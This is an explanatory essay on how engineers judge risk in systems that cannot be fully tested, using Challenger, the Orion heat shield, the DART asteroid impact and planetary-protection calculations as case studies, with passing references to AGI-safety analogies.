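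Steven Byrnes, a physicist, worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm that built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and instruments for spacecraft. He mostly did early design studies, but his *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how colleagues prepared hardware that nobody could try out beforehand.

The engineers began with an exact requirement. For a sensor, it states which quantity the sensor must report, how often, and how much noise and drift are allowed. It also states the temperatures, vibrations and other conditions in which the sensor must work.

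The team then built a model that predicts the performance of the whole from the behavior of its parts. Suppose an instrument must point to within 1 degree, and four of its parts can each bend by up to 0.3 degrees. If all four bend the same way, the errors add up to 1.2 degrees, which exceeds the limit. If the errors are independent, engineers usually combine them as √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6 degrees, which is well within it. The right calculation depends on whether a single cause, such as sunlight warming one side of the craft, can bend all the parts together.

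Engineers next test each stress separately, including vibration, vacuum, heat, cold, radiation and strong acceleration in a centrifuge. Byrnes emphasizes that these tests should produce plenty of measurements to compare with the model, as well as a pass or fail. For example, a circuit might be able to survive 60 °C. If the model predicts 25 °C in the vacuum chamber and the thermometer reads 40 °C, the circuit passes, but the model is missing a source of heating or overestimating the cooling. The same error could hide a temperature that would destroy the circuit in stronger sunlight.

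Redundant parts protect against random failures, and inspectors check the craft at each stage of assembly. Other engineers look for design flaws and study every near miss. Even then, according to Byrnes, nobody really counts on a new device until a realistic full-scale test has matched the predictions.

Some teams succeed without that last step. Byrnes's example is a component of the Parker Solar Probe, which NASA launched in 2018 and which entered the Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona, in 2021. The engineers could not test the component in the corona first, but it worked. The probe had the advantage of approaching gradually. Its first close pass was about 25 million km from the Sun's centre and its closest, in December 2024, was about 7 million km, where sunlight is about 13 times stronger. After each pass, the team could compare the measured temperatures with the model, although it could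 not replace a faulty part. Parker's success, like that of NASA's DART craft, which hit an asteroid on its first attempt, shows that these methods can work, but not how often they do.

### Mars Observer and Viking 1

NASA also prepared Mars Observer carefully, at a cost of $813 million, and launched it in September 1992. Controllers lost contact 11 months later, three days before the craft was due to enter orbit around Mars. They had switched off its transmitter to protect it while the fuel tanks were being pressurised, so there was no data from those minutes. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that propellant had slowly leaked past valves during the flight and collected in the pipes, where fuel and oxidiser then met and burst a pipe.

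Yudkowsky, who uses space probes as an analogy for AI, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that ground tests could not have reproduced 11 months of leakage without gravity. The engineers understood the chemistry, but they had not accounted for propellant in a pipe that should have held none. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made a similar mistake with lithium-7.

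Past experience may have misled the builders. They had adapted much of the craft from Earth satellites, whose service record came from a different regime. Those satellites usually pressurise their tanks soon after launch, before a slow leak can matter.

Viking 1 shows the limits of planning to fix problems later. The lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Controllers sent an update meant to make the battery stop discharging at a minimum voltage instead of after a fixed time, but the update overwrote the antenna-pointing software. Yudkowsky recounts that engineers then tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, without success.

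Viking's repair channel depended on software that a repair could damage. A fallback that needs no instructions from Earth can reduce this risk. When Voyager 2's main receiver failed in 1978, a timer switched the craft to its backup receiver after a week without commands. Such a timer would have helped Viking only if it could also restore the antenna's position and the faulty update had left the timer intact.

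### The first Space Shuttle flight

On 12 April 1981 NASA launched the Space Shuttle Columbia into orbit for the first time, with John Young and Robert Crippen on board. NASA had flown its earlier types of crewed spacecraft without people first. The Shuttle had flown only as a glider, in 1977, when pilots landed a test version released from a carrier aircraft. For the launch and the return from orbit, NASA relied on engine firings, wind-tunnel tests and calculations. The astronauts had ejection seats, but could use them only early in the ascent and near the end of the descent.

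The flight succeeded even though some of the predictions were wrong. The boosters produced a stronger pressure wave at ignition than engineers had expected. During re-entry, a flap at the tail had to move about twice as far as predicted to keep the nose at the right angle, mainly because wind tunnels had not reproduced the behaviour of extremely hot air. Columbia stayed under control because the designers had given the flap enough extra range of movement to cover an error they had not identified.

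About 30 years later, NASA analysts used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate that the earliest flights had each carried roughly a one-in-ten chance of losing the vehicle and crew, about ten times the risk near the programme's end. A safe first flight could hardly have revealed this, because it was 90% likely if the risk was one in ten and almost certain if the risk was one in 10,000.

### Challenger and the two estimates

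The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss when Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the lowest. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

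The flight record could not support either number, because 24 safe flights exclude only a risk above about 12% by the rule of three. Other rockets provided better evidence. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below one in 100. NASA officials argued that the record of uncrewed rockets did not apply because a crewed vehicle received more care. More care may well lower the risk, but nobody had shown a thousandfold reduction.

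The accident was strong evidence for the engineers' estimate. A risk of one in 100 per flight gives a 22% chance of at least one loss in 25 flights, whereas a risk of one in 100,000 gives a chance of about one in 4,000. NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights.

Feynman also explained how some at NASA came to treat O-ring damage as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had burned up to a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. Because a ring could lose its full radius before failing, they spoke of a safety factor of three. But the design did not allow for any erosion. If a crack goes a third of the way through a bridge beam that was meant not to crack, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. Its designers did not predict the crack, so they cannot assume the next one will stop at the same depth.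 Managers relied on a formula for the erosion, but it came from fitting a curve to limited data, without an understanding of how the joint behaved.

Engineers normally test materials first, then parts, then larger assemblies, so that they can find faults while these are cheap to fix. According to Feynman, NASA designed and built the Shuttle's main engine all at once. When its turbine blades cracked, the causes were hard to find and changes were expensive. Feynman thought much better of the flight software, which a separate group tested the way a suspicious customer would.

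### The Orion heat shield

A more recent dispute concerned Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts around the Moon in NASA's Artemis programme. Orion re-enters the atmosphere at almost 40,000 km/h, and its heat shield has no backup (National Geographic, *Artemis II's last test*). The shield is made of Avcoat, a resin that chars and wears away, carrying heat with it.

Apollo capsules and a 2014 Orion test flight had also used Avcoat. For those heat shields, workers injected the material into a honeycomb, cell by cell (Marín, *Artemisa II*, 2026). For Artemis I, NASA switched to 186 separate blocks, which were easier to make and inspect. The earlier flights had therefore tested the material but not the new design.

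On Artemis I, the Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew and returned on 11 December 2022. Engineers found more than 100 places where its heat shield had shed fragments instead of wearing away as predicted. The cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that the structure under the shield reached only 71 °C and was designed for 260 °C. A crew would have survived, but as with the O-rings, that did not mean engineers understood the damage.

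*NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), by the NASA Office of Inspector General, describes other surprises from the flight. Three of the four bolts that had joined the capsule to its service module melted more than expected because the thermal model contained an error. Radiation opened electrical switches 24 times, although nothing in the ground tests had suggested it would. The launch tower's elevator "blast doors" turned out to be fibreglass doors designed to keep out wind. Much of the damage to the tower came from vibrations at 6 to 8 cycles per second, but NASA's acoustic tests had not recorded frequencies below 20.

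In December 2024 NASA announced the cause of the heat-shield damage. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then descended again. The heating eased between the two dips, but the Avcoat kept producing gas. Most of the material was not porous enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked it. Ground tests before the flight had not revealed this because they used stronger heating, which quickly formed a porous layer of char that let the gas escape. The milder conditions were more damaging, even though engineers often assume that a harsh test also covers milder conditions.

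The evidence for this explanation was good. A few patches of the Artemis I shield happened to be porous, and they had not cracked. Engineers also reproduced the cracking in an arc jet, a facility that blasts samples with extremely hot gas, after upgrading it to match the flight conditions more closely. They ran 121 tests in all. Berger reports that an arc-jet test in 2019 had already shown signs of the problem, but officials said the result was ambiguous.

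By then the next capsule already had a shield of the old type. NASA considered but rejected another uncrewed flight around the Moon, a crewed flight near the Earth, and using the improved shield intended for Artemis III. An official told Berger that swapping capsules would have required too many changes, and that NASA was trying to move quickly. NASA could therefore have run another test, but it decided against the delay and expense. Instead it chose a steeper re-entry that would shorten the heating by six or seven minutes, according to figures from Berger and Marín. NASA's Office of Inspector General had warned that changing the path could worsen the damage or introduce new unknowns.

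NASA's engineers also asked what would happen if their explanation was wrong. They exposed the structure under the shield to intense heat for up to ten minutes, longer than the expected heating in flight. They concluded that even if large pieces of Avcoat came off completely, the capsule would hold together and float. In the formula of Ord and colleagues, this test addresses the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A better model of the cracking would not change that chance. The test did not cover the Inspector General's other worry, that fragments of the shield could damage a parachute.

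The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had spent two decades researching heat protection. His *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026) mainly argues that no available model could predict when pieces would break off. NASA's cracking tool relied on flat samples 10 to 15 cm wide, while the real shield is curved and 5 metres across. Camarda compared the tool to the O-ring model used before Challenger. He also noted that 40–45% of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first period of heating, before the lull that NASA blamed for most of the damage. He therefore expected the new path to help little, especially because the Artemis II shield was even less porous than the first.

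Other specialists were divided. Dan Rasky, a retired NASA heat-shield engineer, shared Camarda's objection, according to The New York Times' *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut and materials scientist, had been reluctant to fly on Orion but changed his mind after a meeting in January 2026 where engineers went through their data. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* quotes Paul Hill, who chaired NASA's independent review, as saying that nobody who understood the risks would call the mission safe, but that it would be "as safe now as it's ever been". Camarda objected that Hill's team had no means to run its own tests.

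Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 with four astronauts and landed safely in the Pacific on 10 April. NASA (2026) soon reported much less heat shield damage than on Artemis I, consistent with the arc-jet tests, and its further analysis in October confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. Marín reports that the shield lost material in 9 places, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

The safe landing alone is weak evidence about the risk, for the same reason that the first Shuttle flight was, but the measurements are much more informative. NASA had predicted that the new path would greatly reduce the damage, and Camarda had predicted that it would not. The damage fell about tenfold, which counts strongly against Camarda's forecast and supports NASA's explanation of the cause. The result does not resolve the complaint that NASA cannot calculate when a piece will break off, because engineers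 can learn from tests which conditions to avoid without being able to predict each crack. Later Orion capsules will have more porous Avcoat, so NASA will again have to show how much of the evidence from one shield applies to the next.

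## Asteroid deflection: one full-scale test and what it transfers

Engineers who plan to deflect an asteroid must transfer evidence even further than from one heat shield to the next, because their target will be a body nobody has hit before. Their only full-scale test took place on 26 September 2022, when NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) flew a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moon about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither body threatened the Earth. The European Space Agency's (ESA) Hera probe reached the pair in late 2026 and is examining the damage.

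A real deflection mission would depend on two claims: that the asteroid will hit the Earth, and that a spacecraft can push it far enough to miss. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

### Will it hit?

Astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from the law of gravity, which they have used to make successful predictions for centuries. In October 2008 they found a small asteroid, 2008 TC3, less than a day before it reached Earth. They calculated that it would hit the atmosphere over Sudan, and it did. When they give only a probability of impact, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the measurements. A telescope measures an asteroid's position with a small error, which grows over several years into a long stretch of possible positions.

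The asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres wide, showed how an estimated impact probability can rise and then fall sharply. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) reports that crossing this threshold triggered the first formal asteroid warning to the United Nations' space office. In February the estimated chance of an impact in December 2032 passed 3%. Within days, further observations reduced it almost to zero.

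A simplified example with invented numbers explains the pattern. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along a line when it crosses the Earth's orbit. The Earth covers about 13,000 km of that line. Each new observation shortens the line.

| Length of the line | Chance of impact if the Earth is still on it | If the Earth is off it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million km | 1% | 0 |
| 400,000 km | 3% | 0 |
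| 100,000 km | 13% | 0 |

The probability rises as long as the Earth stays on the shrinking line, and falls to zero once the line no longer includes the Earth. An asteroid that will pass fairly close therefore often looks more dangerous before it looks harmless. The rise does not mean the earlier figure was wrong. If the probabilities are accurate, at most one in three asteroids at 1% will ever reach 3%, and about 97% of those that do will still miss.

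The same thing then happened with the Moon. When 2024 YR4 faded from view in 2025, it had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon (Parolari, *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*, 2026). Astronomers did not expect to see it again until 2028, but then found two short opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*). *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, with a standard error of 800 km. Since the Moon's radius is about 1,700 km, an impact would require an error of about 26 standard deviations. Before these observations the uncertainty was more than 30 times larger, so the Moon covered only a few per cent of the possible positions. The new orbit also rules out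 a collision with the Earth for the next 100 years (AAS Nova, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show*, 2026).

So more observations can settle the first claim, usually long before anyone has to act on it. But waiting for certainty leaves less time for a small push to take effect.

### How hard an impact pushes

A spacecraft that hits an asteroid at several kilometres per second transfers all its momentum (mass times velocity) to the asteroid. The impact also throws rock back the way the spacecraft came, which pushes the asteroid forward, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. The momentum enhancement factor, β (beta), is the total momentum the asteroid gains divided by the spacecraft's own momentum. It is 1 if the debris adds nothing and 2 if the debris adds as much as the spacecraft did.

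For a spacecraft of mass *m* and speed *U* that hits an asteroid of mass *M* head-on, the asteroid's velocity changes by roughly

Δ*v* ≈ β · *mU* / *M*

Before the impact, engineers knew *m* and *U* almost exactly, but not β. *Effects of impact and target parameters* (2022), the forecast published by DART's impact-modelling group, gave a range of 1 to 5 for β, depending on what Dimorphos was made of. Other simulations gave values up to 6.

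Theory could not narrow this range much. The equations for shock waves in rock are well established, but the amount and speed of the debris depend on how strongly the material sticks together, how porous it is, how easily its grains slide and where the boulders lie. Nobody had seen the surface of Dimorphos until DART approached it, or could see below it even then. Laboratory impacts didn't help enough because their targets were far smaller and had no comparable gravity.

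Theory did supply a lower limit on the push. Because momentum is conserved, the asteroid receives at least the spacecraft's momentum unless debris flies out of the far side. A planner can therefore design a mission to succeed at β = 1 and treat any push from debris as margin. This argument covers only the size of the push, not whether the spacecraft will hit the asteroid or whether the asteroid will stay in one piece.

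### The result against the forecast

NASA chose a moon as the target because telescopes on Earth could measure a change in its orbit within weeks. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) gives the predictions made before the impact. The orbit would shorten by about 7 minutes if debris added nothing to the push, and by more than 40 minutes at the highest predicted values of β. NASA had set the minimum for success at 73 seconds, about a sixth of the lowest prediction.

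DART steered itself into Dimorphos, hitting within 25 metres of its centre. Thomas's team then timed the small dips in brightness when one asteroid moved into the other's shadow. The orbital period had fallen from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 22 minutes, a change of 33 minutes with an uncertainty of one minute. A second calculation, which added radar data, gave the same answer.

The deflection was within the published range of predictions, although Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) describes it as larger than models had predicted. It was much larger than the figure for a push without debris. The published range was so wide that the result is weak evidence of the simulations' quality. It is much better evidence for the method, since the spacecraft hit its target and the push was several times the minimum.

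The calculation of β from the 33 minutes goes roughly as follows.

1. Dimorphos orbited at about 17 cm per second. Slowing it drops it into a tighter orbit that takes less time, and for small changes the period shrinks by three times the fraction lost in speed. The period shrank by 4.6%, so Dimorphos lost about 1.5% of its speed, or 2.7 mm per second.
2. DART had a mass of 580 kg and a speed of 6.1 km per second, which gives a momentum of about 3.5 million kg·m/s.
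3. A sphere 151 metres across has a volume of about 1.8 million cubic metres. If Dimorphos has the density that researchers then estimated for the whole pair, 2,400 kg per cubic metre, its mass is about 4.3 billion kg.
4. The spacecraft alone would then have slowed it by 3.5 million / 4.3 billion, or 0.82 mm per second. The measured change is 3.3 times as large.

Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, also allowed for the angles at which the spacecraft arrived and the debris left, and obtained a β of 3.6. This well-known figure depends on the density in step 3, which nobody had measured. For assumed densities from 1,500 to 3,300 kg/m³, the team's average β ranged from 2.2 to 4.9.

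### From 3.6 to about 2

Later work points to the lower end of that range. The impact changed the orbit of Dimorphos around Didymos and also the path of the pair around the Sun. The pair's speed around the Sun changed by only about a hundredth of a millimetre per second. Dimorphos's orbit reveals the combined mass of the pair, so researchers could use this change to calculate β without knowing how much of the mass belongs to Dimorphos. *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection* (2026) reports a value of 2.0, with an uncertainty of 0.3. Chesley, Makadia and colleagues explain in *First detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection* (2025) that a smaller push can produce the measured change in Dimorphos's orbit only if Dimorphos is lighter. They estimate its density at 1,540 kg per cubic metre, well below that of Didymos.

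Images of the debris give a similar answer. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, simulated about a million particles leaving Dimorphos under gravity and the pressure of sunlight. They adjusted the launch conditions until the simulated images matched those from the Hubble telescope and a small Italian satellite that flew past minutes after the impact. Adding up the momentum of the particles gave a β of 2.13 ± 0.19 and a density of about 1,435 kg/m³.

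| Density of Dimorphos (kg per cubic metre) | Mass | Slowing by the spacecraft alone | β from the rough formula | Published β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (assumed) | 4.3 billion kg | 0.8 mm/s | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 1,540 (inferred) | 2.8 billion kg | 1.3 mm/s | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,435 (inferred) | 2.6 billion kg | 1.4 mm/s | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The measured deflection is the same in all three rows. It determined only the ratio of β to the asteroid's mass, so the first estimate of β relied on a reasonable assumption about the mass that now looks wrong. A planner who knew the mass of a new asteroid would expect about 70% more push using a β of 3.6 than using 2.1.

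The simulation by Song's team also shows why β is hard to judge from images of the debris. In a typical solution, particles smaller than 3 cm in radius made up 96% of the area that reflects light but supplied only 59% of the extra push. Debris faster than one metre per second made up 4% of the ejected mass but supplied 71% of the push. Other combinations of settings, with β between 1.7 and 2.5, also fitted the images. The reconstruction relies on assumptions about how the particles scatter light, so its agreement with the orbital measurement is reassuring.

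### What Hera has found

Hera's first close images show a crater that stretches across the full width of the face that DART struck. YubaNet's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026), a copy of ESA's announcement, adds that the boulder fields elsewhere on Dimorphos look just as they did in 2022. ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* reported in 2024 on a simulation study that suggested Hera would find no crater, because the impact had probably remodelled the whole body. The simulation was right that the asteroid would change shape, but wrong about the crater and how far the changes would spread.

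Song's team had inferred a crater between 64 and 96 metres across, but the one in Hera's images looks considerably wider. The estimate refers to the cavity at the moment of excavation, before any of its walls slumped, so the mismatch is not yet a clear failure, though the model will have to account for it.

Dimorphos used to keep one face towards Didymos but now tumbles chaotically. Hundreds of boulders, some a few metres wide, surround the two asteroids, and Hera's controllers must allow for them as the probe moves closer. In a real defence, a follow-up spacecraft might have to fly through similar debris to reach a tumbling target whose shape had changed.

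Hera is due to make the most useful measurement for β, the mass of Dimorphos, which will show directly whether the asteroid's density is nearer 1,500 or 2,400. Greenwood (2026), in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, reports that the probe will move closer in December and release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the asteroid's interior. If the mass matches the recent estimates, researchers will have correctly predicted it before anyone had measured it. They will also be able to test impact codes against a known mass, crater and push together. Cheng's team warned that quite different combinations of strength, porosity and friction can give the same β, so a code that reproduces β alone may do so for the wrong reasons.

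### Other asteroids

A single impact cannot show how much β varies between asteroids. A solid body might throw off less rock than Dimorphos, and a very porous one might absorb more of the blow. A weak one might break into several large pieces, some still heading for Earth. DART did not break up Dimorphos, but a crater as wide as the asteroid suggests engineers should be careful about hitting a similar body much harder.

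The effect of size is easier to calculate. An asteroid twice as wide, with the same density, has eight times the mass, so the same spacecraft changes its velocity by only an eighth as much, assuming that β stays the same. Whether that change is enough depends on the warning time. For an asteroid on a nearly circular orbit around the Sun, a change in speed along the orbit shifts its position by about

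3 · Δ*v* · *t*

after a time *t*. A change of 2.7 mm per second therefore adds up to some 250 km a year, and needs about 25 years to move an asteroid by one Earth radius. With β = 1 instead of 2, the same spacecraft would need about 50 years. For a body twice as wide as Dimorphos, even β = 2 would mean about 200 years. Planners could use a heavier or faster spacecraft, or several of them. They could also send a scout first to measure the mass, which would remove one of the two unknowns that the DART team had to untangle.

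### Nuclear deflection

For a large asteroid or a short warning, the main alternative is a nuclear explosion some distance from the surface. Its X-rays would vaporise a thin layer of rock, and the escaping vapour would push the asteroid the other way. Nobody has tried this in space, where the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions.

In *Simulation of asteroid deflection with a megajoule-class X-ray pulse* (2024), Nathan Moore and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tested the mechanism on pieces of quartz and fused silica about a centimetre across, hung from thin foil in a vacuum chamber. An X-ray pulse from Sandia's Z machine destroyed the foil, releasing the pieces, and vaporised part of each piece's surface. The pieces moved off at about 70 metres per second, close to the speed that the team's simulations predicted. The team scaled up the result and calculated that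 the method could deflect asteroids about 4 km wide.

Such an asteroid is over 300,000 times wider than the samples. The extrapolation is more reasonable than that ratio suggests, because the X-rays heat only a thin surface layer, and a patch of that layer behaves in much the same way on a small sample as on an asteroid. The other assumptions are more doubtful. A bomb's X-rays have a different mix of energies from those of the Z machine, and an asteroid's surface is rough, mixed and often porous, unlike pure silica. The experiment also could not test whether the shock would break up a loose pile of rubble. Weapons laboratories can check parts of their codes against old nuclear tests, but none of those tests deflected an asteroid. DART's result doesn't fill the gap, because its push came from rock thrown out of a crater rather than vapour leaving a wide area of the surface.

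## Planetary protection: limiting contamination by unknown life

Planetary protection aims to limit biological contamination by spacecraft that visit other worlds, including contamination by organisms that may not exist. A lander could carry microbes from Earth to a place where they can grow, which is called forward contamination. A returning capsule could bring back an organism that harms people, crops or ecosystems, which is called back contamination.

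Forward contamination mainly threatens science. If Earth life spread on Mars, biologists might never learn whether Mars had life of its own, and nobody knows how to remove microbes from a planet. Back contamination could be far worse, but nobody knows whether there is anything harmful to bring back.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states to avoid both. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains a voluntary policy that helps them comply.

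### Multiplying the chances

In 1965 the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman published a way to calculate the risk of contaminating Mars. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* gives a later form of it, which in simplified notation is

*C* ≈ *N* · *R* · *S* · *I* · *L* · *G*

Here *C* is the chance of contamination and *N* is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation. *R* is the fraction that survive sterilisation. The other factors are the chances that a microbe survives the journey (*S*), that the craft reaches the surface (*I*), that the microbe escapes from the hardware (*L*) and that it then grows (*G*).

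An ordinary Mars lander may currently carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Suppose that a lander carries that many, one spore in ten survives the journey, the craft is certain to reach the ground, and one surviving spore in 100 escapes. Without sterilisation, the lander would release an expected 300,000 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 300 live spores. If heating before launch kills all but one spore in 10,000, the expected number falls to 0.03.

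Engineers can estimate these factors from laboratory tests, models of the hardware and records of past crashes. Estimates of the chance of growth have much less scientific support, and those published between 1964 and 1978 varied by a factor of ten billion. The table uses four values from that period.

| Assumed chance that a spore grows | Contamination risk, unsterilised | Contamination risk, heated |
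|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (extreme upper limit before Viking) | 1 in 33 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 1 in 1 million (NASA's value for Viking) | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 33 million |
| 1 in 1 billion (best estimate before Viking) | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 33 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion (1978 upper value, surface away from the poles) | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 330 billion |

If the limit for one mission is one in 10,000, the lander needs heating under the first two assumptions but not under the last two. NASA faced a similar choice before the Viking landings of 1976. According to the National Academies, it assumed a chance of growth about 1,000 times higher than its review committee's best estimate, and therefore had to sterilise the entire lander with heat. This treatment is expensive and can damage equipment, and the decision to use it depended on the chance of growth, the factor scientists knew least about.

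### The limits

COSPAR's first limit, set in 1964, allowed a craft bound for a planet's surface or atmosphere less than a one in 10,000 chance of carrying a living organism. In 1969, COSPAR limited the chance of contaminating a planet to one in 1,000 over the whole period in which scientists expected to search for life there. Each spacefaring nation received a share of this allowance. Under one study's forecast of 64 flights to Mars by 2000, equal shares would have allowed each flight a risk of about one in 64,000.

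American advisers later recommended that each mission to Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice, have at most a one in 10,000 chance of contaminating that ocean. The National Research Council explains that they chose this figure for consistency with COSPAR's earlier rule, although that rule had limited the chance of carrying a living organism at all. COSPAR workshops extended the newer limit to other icy bodies.

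The Viking landers found Mars less hospitable than many had hoped, and experts lowered their estimates of the chance that Earth life could grow there, though they still disagreed about the numbers. In 1984 COSPAR replaced the calculation with categories based on the destination and the type of mission, and it later set limits on spore counts for Mars landers. An ordinary lander may carry up to 300,000 spores on its surfaces. The limit is 30 for a craft that enters a region where Earth life might grow, or for the parts that touch that region.

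These limits are much easier to apply, since technicians only have to count spores. But they are based on how clean the Viking landers were before and after heating. The National Academies point out that choosing such a level implies some value for the chance of growth, so planners still rely on a guess about that chance, even though they no longer have to write it down.

The counts are also uncertain because the test misses many organisms. Technicians heat a sample to 80 °C and count the colonies that grow in a dish within three days, but fewer than 1% of the kinds of microbe in nature have ever grown in a laboratory.

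### Microbes that share a fate

The formula also treats the fate of each microbe as independent. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, objected that all the microbes on a lander arrive on the same planet. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that Mars is hospitable to every Earth microbe, and that otherwise it kills them all. Releasing a million microbes then carries the same one-in-10,000 risk as releasing one. But the Sagan–Coleman formula would give a risk of one in 100 for only a hundred microbes.

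Harrison and North thought the truth lay between these extremes. This kind of dependence makes the real risk lower than the calculated one.

Other connections could raise the risk of contamination. A crash might release far more microbes than a soft landing and leave them far from the intended site, perhaps near the poles, where scientists thought liquid water was most likely. Harrison and North therefore proposed a separate calculation for each kind of landing, like the branches of an event tree. North, Judd and Pezier (1974) developed the idea in *Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars*. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* puts the resulting probability of contamination at six in a million for each Viking lander.

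The worst problem is dependence between the stages of the journey. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* (2012) examined a calculation made for Europa in 2000, which put the risk of contamination at 3.8 in 100,000, below the limit. The calculation multiplied the fraction of microbes that survive the cruise by the fraction that survive the radiation near Jupiter. But the cruise also exposes microbes to radiation, so the survivors are likely to be the toughest.

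Suppose, for illustration, that the cruise kills all but one in 1,000 microbes, and Jupiter's radiation does the same. Multiplying the two survival rates, which assumes they are independent, gives one survivor in a million. But if the same hardy strain survives both, one in 1,000 remains, and the true risk is 1,000 times the calculated one.

The council concluded that nobody could confidently estimate most of the factors, even to the nearest power of ten. Its main exception was the chance of landing where the surface exchanges material with the ocean, which geologists can estimate from the area of those regions.

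### Decision trees

The council recommended that planners stop multiplying these factors unless data clearly established the value, variation and independence of each one. For icy bodies, it proposed seven yes-or-no questions instead. These cover whether the destination could support Earth life, whether microbes could reach a habitable part of it, and whether they could survive treatment and adapt. If any of the first six answers is "yes", current data rule out a condition necessary for contamination, and the mission needs no strict measures. If only the seventh answer is "yes", sealed parts need moderate heating. If every answer is "no", engineers must sterilise the craft thoroughly or cancel the mission.

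The advantage is that one well-supported answer can be enough. If a moon has no liquid water, planners do not need to know how well spores resist radiation. The approach also keeps them from combining uncertain numbers into one that looks reassuringly small.

But scientists still need judgement to use a decision tree. The council's questions are about what "current data indicate", so scientists have to decide how much evidence justifies a "yes". A single "yes" can release a mission, even if it is mistaken. Partial measures, such as reducing the number of microbes a hundredfold, also count for little in the tree.

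Harrison and North made the best case for calculation. Few people can directly judge whether an event has a chance of one in 10,000 or one in a million, but they can judge each step leading to it, given the step before. Writing the steps down also shows where experts disagree. The method works if experts estimate each step this way, but those behind the Europa calculation did not. Calculation also cannot supply missing knowledge about growth, so a yes-or-no question is safer when growth decides the result and the answer "uncertain" leads to stricter protection.

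COSPAR (2026) combines the two approaches in its current policy. It assumes that every icy world needs protection unless a mission team can show that the chance of any part of the craft reaching a place warmer than −28 °C within 1,000 years is below one in 10,000. No known Earth organism can multiply below that temperature. The team does not have to estimate growth, because any contact with a warmer place counts as a potential problem. For Jupiter's moon Ganymede, researchers calculated that material would need at least 7,000 years to reach such a place.

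This bounding argument will probably not work for Europa or Saturn's moon Enceladus, which may have water close to the surface. For these moons, COSPAR still asks teams to estimate microbes' survival through cruise, radiation and landing, using conservative values for poorly known factors. These are largely the factors the council had advised against multiplying.

### The Apollo quarantine

NASA first faced the problem of back contamination when it planned to bring astronauts home from the Moon. In 1962 Sagan warned of a remote possibility that they would carry deadly organisms. Most scientists doubted that anything lived on the Moon, but Prologue Magazine recounts that no politician was publicly willing to take even a remote risk. NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to isolate the crews and their samples.

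The quarantine had a large gap at the start because Apollo 11's capsule vented air as it descended on its return in July 1969, and recovery workers opened it at sea. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, told the Deccan Herald that "we would have been toast" if lunar organisms able to reproduce in the ocean had been present.

In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, the historian Degroot (2023) found many breaches of containment in the laboratory, where faults included defective autoclaves (machines that sterilise equipment with steam). IFLScience quotes his conclusion that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". According to the Deccan Herald, he also found that officials were not open about the risks.

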